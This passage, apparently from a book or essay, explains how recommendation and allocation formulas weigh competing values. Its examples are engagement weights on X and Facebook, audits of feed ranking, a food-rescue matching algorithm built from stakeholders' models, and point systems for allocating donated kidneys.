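| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score with equal weights | Score with replies weighted ten times |
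|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

Post A might be a friend's holiday photograph and post B a provocative remark about immigration. Post A ranks first if likes and replies have equal weight, but post B ranks first once a reply counts for more than 1.5 likes. The model estimates only whether the user will reply, so a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one.

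Twitter published its weights in 2023. Social Media Today listed 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. A reply that the tweet's author then responded to had a weight of 75. Blocking, muting, reporting and clicking "not interested" have negative weights, according to documentation of X's current code hosted by Mintlify. In the example above, suppose "not interested" had a weight of −50 and the user had a 1% chance of clicking it on post B. With replies weighted ten times, B's score would fall from 0.54 to 0.04 and A would lead again. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds, but would prefer more explicit controls.

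How much an action affects a post's score depends on both its weight and how likely the user is to take it. X released its working weights in August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. But if a user is 100 times as likely to like a post as to copy its link, likes add 2.5 times as much to the score.

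The weights also change often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the X user Peter Mick compared successive releases and found that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in early December, almost 79 times the weight of a like. According to Mick, X has also started to label posts that fish for replies and to ignore predicted replies when ranking those posts, though Mick could not confirm that the second change was switched on. If it is, X has accepted that some replies are not a sign of a good post.

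### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook changed its News Feed weights in 2018. That January, Adam Mosseri announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would favour posts that start conversations, especially among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site.

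*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, describes another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Multipliers depended on how closely the people were connected. Before multipliers, a post with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while one with 10 likes and 20 significant comments would earn 610. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook valued reactions above likes as a sign of a stronger emotional response. The angry face was one of these reactions, so it also earned five points.

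The change met some of its aims. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one internal memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt the quality of their feeds had declined.

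Publishers and political parties complained too. Jonah Peretti, head of BuzzFeed, wrote that a post about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He said its articles on self-care and animals, meanwhile, struggled. If the ranking had counted all 16,000 comments as significant, they would have carried as much weight as 480,000 likes. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had shifted from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

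Publishers had a commercial reason to complain. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and the community news site Topix lost 53%. But Facebook's own researchers reached similar conclusions and found misinformation and violent content unusually common among reshares. A company spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but it does not answer the complaint that the weights boosted divisive posts.

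This case meets the conditions for a hidden value conflict because a quarrel earned points as a success, publishers and parties could say what was being lost, and changing the formula changed what people saw. In tests, giving less credit for shares and comments further down a chain of reshares reduced false content about civic and health topics, and Facebook made that change for those topics in 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, proposed extending it. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook had introduced that metric for the sake of well-being, and it was now a reason to reject a change meant to improve people's feeds.

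### The audit of Twitter's feed

Outsiders can rarely run the tests that Facebook ran on itself. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study without Twitter's help, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who could take part up to four times. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed.

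Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet. They said what emotions the author expressed and what they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet changed their feelings about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The comparison with the latest tweets matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. The table gives the difference between the tweets Twitter's algorithm picked and the latest ones in standard deviations, which measure how much the latest tweets varied among themselves.

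| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

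In an earlier version, Milli and colleagues reported that 62% of the political tweets the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility to the other side appeared in 46% and 38%, respectively. Tweets from the other side made up 16% of the algorithm's political tweets and 11% of those in the chronological feed, so the algorithm did not isolate people from those they disagreed with.

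Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. Yet participants only slightly preferred its tweets to the latest ones overall, and for political tweets they preferred the latest. A feed can therefore increase the time users spend on a site without giving them more of what they say they want.

Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by what people said they wanted. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's own. But the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the other side and less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

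Many people evidently don't mind hostility aimed at their opponents. A feed could satisfy every user's stated wishes and still harm people who weren't surveyed about it. Surveying each user about their own feed will not resolve this conflict between groups.

Because the scale had only three values, many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed satisfied people's stated preferences equally well but contained much less hostility. The trade-off would return if there were no ties left to break and a platform had to choose between a hostile tweet that a user wanted and a civil one that they did not.

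The audit covered only one point in time, and participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The stated-preference feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm. People might have welcomed civil tweets from people with opposing politics if the pool had contained more of them.

### Whether survey answers are truer than behaviour

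Economists have often trusted what people do (revealed preferences) over what they say (stated preferences). Someone may say in a survey that she wants documentaries and then spend the evening watching celebrity gossip. She gave up nothing by answering this way, and may have done so because it seemed respectable. On this view, ranking by survey answers would give people the feed they think they ought to want rather than the one they would choose when using the app.

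The objection is a good reason not to treat survey answers as the truth about what people want, but behaviour doesn't provide that truth either. A click or a reply is often poor evidence that the user wants more of the same. People reply to posts because they agree, because they are furious or because a friend has made a mistake. Survey answers also predict some behaviour that clicks don't. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a service.

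Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared different kinds of engagement with people's values. In autumn 2024, they asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, using a psychological scheme of 19 values such as caring, tradition and security. A language model then identified the values expressed by the posts in each person's feed, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the two rankings of values.

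Posts from the accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. Among those posts, the ones X's algorithm promoted conflicted slightly with people's values, at −0.15. The table shows these results by party, along with people's own engagement.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that X's algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
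| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The choice between surveys and behaviour therefore also depends on which behaviour is measured. Likes and reposts fit people's stated values fairly well, but replies, which X has weighted far more heavily, do not. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm learns from the replies, and it shows them more such posts, but they have not tested this causally. The evidence about replies is also thin. It comes from 961 recorded actions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. In a repeat of the main study, the posts the algorithm promoted again ran against Democrats' values but fitted Republicans' values very slightly.

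A mismatch between a feed and a user's values isn't always a failure, since a person who cares deeply about the environment may want to read what opponents of climate policy are planning. But participants thought that the algorithm fitted their values better than it did, so if X had only surveyed them on whether the feed reflected their values, it would have underestimated the mismatch.

### Fairness to the people being recommended

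A ranking affects users, but it also affects the people whose songs, videos or businesses compete for the top places. Researchers call this a multistakeholder problem. The music service discussed earlier had to balance listeners' tastes against unknown artists' chances of being heard, and *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) adds the platform's interest in revenue.

Suppose a listener saves 20% of the songs they hear by established artists and 15% of those by newcomers. They would save an average of 2 songs from a ten-song playlist of established artists, and 1.85 if three of the places went to newcomers. Listeners would lose little and newcomers would gain their only route to an audience, but a platform that measures saves would record only the loss. The difference in save rates might be temporary if listeners save fewer songs by newcomers partly because they don't know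 them yet.

Deciding what would be fair to creators is harder, and researchers seldom ask them. Jessie Smith's dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), is based on five studies with more than 100 people. Smith notes that developers usually adopt a standard definition of fairness and assume it suits everyone. She held focus groups with content creators and dating app users, whose posts and profiles the systems recommend, and recorded the fairness goals, definitions and metrics they proposed. Other studies examined the views of staff at the streaming service Spotify and of users and staff at Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Among Kiva's staff, Smith found several ways of reasoning about fairness, with tensions between them.

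Lending shows why a standard definition can go wrong. A hypothetical lending site has 2,000 page views to divide among three borrowers, whose loans each go ahead only if ten lenders join. A view of the first borrower's page brings a lender 3% of the time, perhaps because the photograph is appealing. The rates for the second and third borrowers are 1% and 0.5%.

| Rule for dividing the views | Views for each borrower | Lenders attracted | Loans that go ahead |
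|---|---|---|---|
| Equal views | 667, 667, 667 | 20, 7, 3 | 1 |
| Equal numbers of lenders | 200, 600, 1,200 | 6, 6, 6 | 0 |
| As many loans as possible | 333, 1,000, 667 | 10, 10, 3 | 2 |

Each rule can be defended. Showing the borrowers equally often treats them alike. Giving them equal numbers of lenders makes up for the first borrower's unearned advantage, but in this example nobody gets a loan. The last rule helps the most people, but not the third borrower, who might need the money most. Lenders may dislike all three rules, because they came to find a borrower whose story appeals to them. A metric that counted clicks would not reflect any of these considerations.

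Forster and colleagues propose giving each group of stakeholders its own language-model agent, which would rank the options by that group's aims before a voting rule combines the rankings. This would make the competing aims visible, but it only works if somebody has correctly identified what each group wants. Forster and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have paid too little attention to drawing out and checking stakeholders' values. An agent for "musicians" would also have to represent both famous and unknown musicians, who compete for the same places in the ranking.

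### Putting stated values into the ranking

The most common remedy adds survey answers to the score. A platform asks a small share of users a question such as "How interested are you in this post?" and trains a model to predict how others would answer. The predicted answer then becomes another term in the formula:

Score = engagement score + v × P(user would say yes)

In the earlier example, with replies weighted ten times, post B led post A by 0.54 to 0.20. Suppose the user would say yes to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.2. Post A then overtakes B once v, the weight on the survey answer, exceeds 0.85. According to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024), YouTube has long used viewer surveys in this way to bring its recommendations closer to what viewers find satisfying. But survey answers are scarcer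 than clicks and therefore harder to predict, and Milli and colleagues say engagement still dominates on most platforms.

Other systems score posts for particular values and let users choose among those values. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and others that uses language models to assess posts on 78 qualities, including wisdom and usefulness. Users can then re-rank their feeds in real time. They can ask for "more useful posts" directly instead of relying on the system to infer this preference from likes.

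It also raises the problem of labels again. Which posts a language model labels as wise depends on its training and on whoever wrote its instructions, so two users who ask for more wisdom may get the same posts that only one of them finds wise. Few people are likely to adjust 78 settings anyway. Milli and colleagues cite research showing that users often struggle to get the recommendations they say they want, even with controls.

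Ready-made feeds require less effort from users. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed with its own rules and lets other users subscribe to it. A birdwatcher can follow a feed of bird photographs without knowing how it ranks them. People with different values can therefore use the same network without agreeing on how to rank posts. But judging by the results of the stated-preference feed, some users would probably choose a feed of posts that are polite to their own side and rude to everyone else.

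### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Some researchers want rankings to serve a social goal as well as individual users' wishes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five alternative rankings could reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. A browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of volunteers in the United States for six months around the 2024 election. The final sample was 9,386 people, including 2,729 whose feeds did not change.

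The five rankings worked as follows:

- One moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- A third replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, such as liberals taking a typically conservative position.
- A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
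- The last added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources, up to 15% of the feed.

Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. Individually, only the ranking that moved hostile posts down and the one that added news had a statistically significant effect. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

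The result deserves some caution because Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. Without a correction, ten independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time even if none of the rankings had any effect. However, the estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, and an earlier experiment on X had found a similar reduction of 2.1 degrees. The effect might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, including on phones, which the extension could not reach.

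The rankings reduced the time people spent per day by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. On X, then, reducing hostility did not necessarily reduce the time people spent there. The apparent conflict between the company's interests and society's may have been partly a factual mistake about which posts keep people reading. On Facebook the conflict seems real, although the loss was small.

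Across the five rankings, people also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The drop was clearest for the rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that bad news and uncomfortable opinions may be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones that people valued. The news ranking therefore helped to reduce hostility but made the feed worse for its readers, so whether to keep it depends on whether social peace matters more than users' enjoyment.

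The ranking that moved hostile posts down did better on both measures, reducing hostility without a significant drop in users' experience. It relied on Perspective API, so a platform adopting it after that service closes would have to build or find a replacement.

Participants agreed to join the experiment and answered surveys about it, but they did not choose the goal or the rankings. Expert judges assessed competition entries, and the researchers picked three of the entries and added two rankings of their own. That is reasonable for an experiment, because participants who chose their own rankings would have been hard to compare. A company that imposed the same goal on everyone would need a stronger justification, particularly since some users might think hostility towards the other party is deserved.

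### Consulting users and letting them decide

Surveying users can involve the same questions as letting them set the objective, so the two are easy to confuse. They differ in what the operator still controls after hearing the answers.

| Arrangement | What users control | What the operator controls |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction survey | Nothing directly | The whole formula |
| Survey-trained ranking | Their answers about posts | The question and the weight on the answers |
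| Re-ranking by chosen values | The weight on each value in their own feed | Which values are available and how the system detects them |
| User-built feeds | Which feed they use, or its rules if they build one | Which posts and data feed builders can use |

Facebook consulted users through surveys in 2018. Many said that their feeds had got worse, but the company remained free to keep its formula. It later used surveys in deciding to show less political content, so consultation can have an effect, but only when the operator chooses to act on it. X has published its weights, so anyone can now see that a predicted "not interested" cancels out almost 79 likes, but nobody outside the company can change this.

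Giving each user control over their own feed goes much further and is probably the best answer to differences of taste. It is less effective against problems that come from what the ranking encourages people to write. The Polish party posted more attacks because attacks spread well across Facebook as a whole. A user who switched to a gentler feed might have seen fewer of them, but the party in their country would still have had an incentive to write them. Removing that incentive means changing the default ranking that most people use, so someone has to decide on behalf of users who disagree about how much a reply should count.

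## Turning priorities into weights: donated food and kidneys

A donated kidney can go to only one patient and a carload of bread to only one charity, so people who disagree about who should come first need a shared ranking, whereas users of a social network can each have their own feed. A food charity in Pittsburgh and the American kidney transplant system both asked stakeholders how much each consideration should count, to guide the weights in a formula.

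The charity 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and caterers and sends it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees called dispatchers choose a recipient for each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year working with the charity's stakeholders on an algorithm that recommends recipients. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

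Shops with food to spare are often in wealthier areas. Sending the food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time, but poorer neighbourhoods may not get enough. Lee and colleagues treated this as a trade-off between efficiency, which they defined by distance, and equity, which meant giving to recipients in greater need.

### Learning one person's weights

The study had 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Three were staff, eight came from recipient organisations, six were volunteers and six were donors. Each participant built a model of their own priorities.

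The researchers drew on earlier interviews to choose eight factors, including travel time, poverty in the neighbourhood an organisation serves, the number of people it serves and the weeks since its last donation. A web application then generated pairs of made-up recipients, and participants chose which one in each pair should get the food. Each participant answered 40 to 50 of these questions while thinking aloud.

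The model assumes that a person gives each option a score, called a utility, by multiplying its factors by personal weights and adding up the results:

U(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is a factor and each β is the weight this person puts on it. Suppose a volunteer's weights are −0.5 for travel time, 0.3 for poverty and 0.2 for the time since the last donation, with every factor on a scale from 0 to 1.

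| | Travel time | Poverty | Time since last donation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Distant shelter | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.13 |

The shelter wins despite the longer drive. The two would tie if the weight on travel time were −0.8.

People don't answer such questions with perfect consistency, so the model adds random variation to each utility. If the variation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of choosing x over y is:

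P(x over y) = Φ((U(x) − U(y)) ÷ (σ√2))

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. With σ at 0.1, the volunteer would choose the shelter about 80% of the time. Training adjusts the weights until the predicted choices fit the ones the person made. It can't distinguish someone who feels torn from someone who isn't paying attention, because both give variable answers. The formula also can't express a preference for medium-sized organisations, because the score can only rise or fall steadily with size.

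In another session, participants built a second model by writing explicit rules that gave points to each factor. One volunteer had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones, and decided while writing the rules that size should not matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models.

This produced 23 learned models and 15 sets of rules. The 15 people who had both compared them without knowing which was which. Ten chose the learned model as the better representation of their beliefs, and five chose their rules. On 50 new pairs, the learned models generally predicted people's choices better than the rules did, but the test favours them because the new questions had the same format as the training questions. The director of a shelter and pantry chose his rules even though they matched only 76% of his answers, compared with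 90% for the learned model. According to Lee and colleagues, he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

### Letting the models vote

For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The Borda rule, a voting method, then combines the rankings. With m options, each voter gives m − 1 points to their top choice, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, so b wins with 3 points, ahead of a with 2 and c with 1.

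| Option | Points from the voter who prefers a | Points from the voter who prefers b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Option b wins, but if c drops out, each voter gives one point to their favourite, and a and b tie. In food rescue, whether a third organisation is open that afternoon could therefore affect which of two others gets the bread. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule because it is fairly simple and copes well with errors in the estimated rankings, which is useful when a model predicts how each person would vote.

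Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. All but one thought this should depend on people's roles. Lee and colleagues averaged the participants' answers and divided each group's share equally among its members' models.

| Group | Models | Share of votes | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
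| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

One employee's model therefore counts about as much as five from recipient organisations. Participants gave staff more votes because staff run the service and know it best. That is a good reason to trust staff about which deliveries are practical, but a weaker reason to give them nearly half the say over how to weigh poverty against a longer drive.

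The dispatcher sees the twelve organisations with the most points and each group's average ranking of them, then makes the final choice. The top twelve often included no group's favourite. An option can win under the Borda rule because everybody finds it acceptable, even if nobody likes it best. Seven participants wanted the screen to show each group's first choice as well.

### What the food models revealed

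All the participants considered both distance and need, and distance was among every group's three most important factors. But staff put considerably more weight on travel time and the time since the last donation than on anything else, while the other groups gave roughly equal weight to everything except an organisation's size.

This is closer to a value tension than a group conflict, since nobody wanted to ignore poor neighbourhoods or waste volunteers' time. But it troubled one volunteer, who cared most about poverty, income and access to fresh food. She thought the algorithm was fair because many people had built it, but she trusted the charity less after seeing its staff's priorities.

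Staff had also wrongly assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips. One volunteer's model put travel time far ahead of everything else, but another gave it the same weight as recipients' needs. An employee suggested that staff had heard mainly from volunteers who disliked long drives: "I think you end up hearing from the people who care." Employees also discovered, only by comparing their own models, that some of them favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones.

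Lee and colleagues then tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all. The index fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. The median distance also fell, from 6.15 to 5.5 miles, while the median poverty rate in the areas receiving food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%.

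The uneven distribution had therefore not been necessary to keep trips short. Lee and colleagues attribute it partly to dispatchers relying on memory, which led them to pick organisations they had used recently. Equity and efficiency would still conflict once better matching had achieved these easy gains. The gains might also be smaller in practice, because the simulation left out some of the constraints that dispatchers face, such as organisations turning donations down.

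The Gini index also differs from equity as Lee and colleagues defined it. The index is lowest when every recipient gets the same number of donations, whether it is a pantry serving 500 people a month or an after-school programme serving 20. Picking recipients at random produced an even lower figure, 32, but ignored need.

The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally don't know how food rescue works and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead, so an animal shelter employee had a model in the vote but no pantry client did.

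The algorithm needed weights for need as well as distance, and clients know which food they can use and how hard it is to get elsewhere. Their unfamiliarity with the logistics is only a reason not to ask them about driving routes. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in later work.

### Kidneys and "life years from transplant"

Kidney patients and their families have had more opportunity to argue about the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys, and the stakes are higher. Many people whose kidneys have failed survive on dialysis, usually with a machine that filters their blood, but they tend to live longer with a transplant. There are far fewer donated kidneys than people who need one.

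In the 2000s, a committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the American rules for allocating organs, considered an objective called life years from transplant, or LYFT. In its simplest form:

LYFT = expected years of life with a transplant − expected years without one

Suppose a 30-year-old would live another 15 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old would live another 5 years without one and 10 with one. The younger patient gains 15 years and the older one 5, so the kidney goes to the younger one. Members of the public objected that this put older people at a disadvantage.

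The objection would apply even to perfect survival predictions, which would have favoured younger patients just as much. Both patients in the example would double their remaining years, so a formula that compared proportions would rank them equally. Choosing to count years means deciding that 15 more years for the younger patient matter more than 5 for the older one.

In 2011 the committee proposed a compromise known as 20/80. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest would go first to the 20% of candidates likely to live longest after a transplant. For the other 80%, candidates within 15 years of the donor's age would get priority. The committee dropped age matching because it risked breaking federal law against age discrimination. The rule that took effect in December 2014 kept the 20% match and relied heavily on waiting time for most other kidneys. For patients who had begun dialysis before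 joining the list, waiting time counted from the start of dialysis.

Age still affects who gets the longest-lasting kidneys because the survival score includes it, along with diabetes, previous transplants and time on dialysis. The cut-off also treats nearly identical people differently. OPTN (2022) noted in its kidney committee minutes that a routine update of the reference data would move some candidates from 21% to 20% and give them extra priority, though their health had not changed.

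OPTN's board had already approved a framework without such boundaries in December 2018, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys & Pancreata Request for Feedback* (2022). Under this framework, called continuous distribution, each candidate gets points for considerations such as medical urgency and expected survival, and the total determines their place in line. Somebody has to decide how many points each consideration is worth.

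### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

OPTN gathered people's views using the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare two considerations at a time and say which matters more, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The method treats the answers as ratios and converts them into weights.

A surgeon might think urgency is three times as important as survival and six times as important as waiting time, and survival is twice as important as waiting time. These judgments form a table in which each number is how many times as important the row's factor is as the column's.

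| | Urgency | Survival | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Waiting time | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Every column has the proportions 6:2:1. Dividing each number by their sum, 9, gives weights of 0.67 for urgency, 0.22 for survival and 0.11 for waiting time.

Real answers rarely fit together so neatly. The surgeon might say that urgency is only four times as important as waiting time, although 3 × 2 is 6. The columns then have different proportions, and AHP looks for the weights that fit the whole table best. If A is the table and w the list of weights, it solves:

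A × w = λ × w

Multiplying the table by the right weights returns the same weights, all enlarged by the same number λ. When the answers agree perfectly, λ equals n, the number of considerations. Inconsistent answers make λ larger, so Saaty used the excess to check for consistency:

Consistency index = (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1)

Consistency ratio = consistency index ÷ average index for tables filled in at random

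For three considerations, the random average is about 0.58. Saaty advised people to reconsider their answers if the ratio is above 0.1. With 4 instead of 6, the surgeon's λ is about 3.02 and the ratio about 0.02, which is acceptable.

Suppose someone says that urgency is twice as important as survival, survival twice as important as waiting time, and waiting time twice as important as urgency. These answers are circular, so λ is 3.5, the index is 0.25 and the ratio is 0.43, far above the limit. The weights still come out at one third each, the same as for a person who thinks all three matter equally, so without the check nobody could tell the two people apart by their weights.

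The check examines one person's answers at a time, so it does not detect disagreement between people. Suppose a patient who has waited nine years weights urgency, survival and waiting time at 2:1:4. The patient's answers and the surgeon's are each perfectly consistent.

| | Urgency | Survival | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Patient | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

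The average weights put urgency first, as the surgeon did, and hide that the patient put waiting time first. Averaging can therefore change who gets a kidney. For example, two candidates might have equal survival prospects, each rated 0.5. One is urgent (rated 1) but has waited a short time (0.2), and the other is not urgent (0) but has waited a very long time (1). The surgeon's weights give the urgent candidate 0.80 and the long-waiting one 0.22. The patient's weights give them 0.47 and 0.64, so the long-waiting candidate would get the kidney. With the average weights, the urgent candidate wins by 0.64 to 0.43. A committee that sees only the average can't tell that the patient would have chosen differently.

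### The 2022 weighting exercise

OPTN ran its exercise for kidneys online from January to March 2022. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people took part. Of these, 65% were professionals at transplant hospitals, 10% were patients (including recipients and family members) and 1% were members of the public or described themselves as "other". Most of the rest worked in medicine, research, laboratories or the organisations that recover organs from donors.

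Participants compared eight considerations in pairs, for 28 pairs in total. To make the choices concrete, the exercise described candidates at the extremes, such as a "medically urgent" person who could no longer have dialysis and someone who had waited 10 to 15 years. Overall, medical urgency ranked first and living near the donor hospital ranked last.

The overall result leans towards the views of hospital professionals because so many of them took part. Larkin therefore also presents a version that gives six groups equal weight, but in it the four or so members of the public count as much as about 280 hospital professionals. Neither version represents the American public, and Larkin reminds the committee that the exercise was not an opinion survey.

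Larkin's April report for OPTN found "variability" in the groups' weights. In August, *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2022) described "general consistency" in the same results. OPTN (2022) reconciled the two descriptions in a working group's minutes by noting that the groups prioritised the considerations similarly but gave them different weights. The weights matter because a points system uses them, so two groups with the same ranking can still produce different waiting lists.

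When the kidney committee discussed the results, its chair noticed that patients and the general public put more weight than other groups on helping people who had donated an organ, and less on medical urgency. Another member pointed out that the public also cared more about long waits, while staff who recover organs cared more about nearby candidates. The vice chair wondered whether people had misunderstood "medical urgency". According to OPTN, a different member thought patients might be worried about their own living donors, who could need a kidney one day.

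A clearer definition would bring the groups together if patients had misunderstood the term, but not if they were thinking about what they owe their donors. The written comments support the second explanation for at least some people. One living donor described a promise that the weights alone don't record: donors had been told they would move to the top of the list if they ever needed a transplant. The donor wrote that lowering donors' priority would be acting in bad faith.

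Participants may also give a factor a low weight because they distrust it. One participant opposed using medical urgency because it was "very prone to gaming", presumably by hospitals that might exaggerate a patient's condition. This person may care as much as others do about patients who cannot have dialysis. The disagreement is partly factual, and better checks on who counts as urgent might resolve it.

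### From weights to points

The exercise settled only part of the formula. OPTN planned to calculate each candidate's score by multiplying three numbers for every consideration and adding up the results:

Score = Σ weight × candidate's rating × donor modifier

The donor modifier turns a consideration on or off depending on the kidney. For example, under the scheme in the working group's minutes, people who need a kidney after an earlier liver transplant would get about 6% of the total score for this, but only for kidneys outside the 20% likely to last longest.

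Participants did not choose the ratings, which can matter as much as the weights. The working group decided that a candidate would earn the full weight for waiting time after ten years, and more for waiting longer. If waiting time is worth 20 points, each year adds 2. Had the group set the mark at five years, each year would have added 4, and waiting would have had twice as much influence on the order of candidates, even though the weight participants chose stayed the same.

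One member of the working group then asked about race. Staff from the registry that analyses transplant data explained that African Americans tend to join the list with more waiting time because doctors refer them late. The member replied that making long waits count for less could preserve that disadvantage, according to OPTN. The technical choice of a curve's shape thus involved a dispute about fairness that the question "how important is waiting time?" had not raised.

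Larkin and White describe the public's weights as a guide for choosing which policies to simulate, alongside public comments, the committees' own priorities and legal requirements. OPTN did not intend to copy the weights directly into the formula. Using them as a guide makes sense when most participants come from one profession, but it also means that participants couldn't know how much difference their answers would make.

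Faster simulations later gave the committee another way to choose. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes software that simulates a year of allocation in about 15 seconds instead of more than six hours. It presents results from 50,000 simulated policies and highlights four that balance the objectives differently. Committee members can compare the policies' simulated outcomes instead of arguing about whether urgency deserves 30 points or 35. They still have to choose a policy, and someone who thinks LYFT was unfair to older patients may object to all four highlighted policies.

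In 2025, one participant in a public discussion said that continuous distribution closely resembled LYFT, which the community had rejected. The remark appears in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), alongside comments calling the new approach promising and more equitable.

### Where the kidney reform stands

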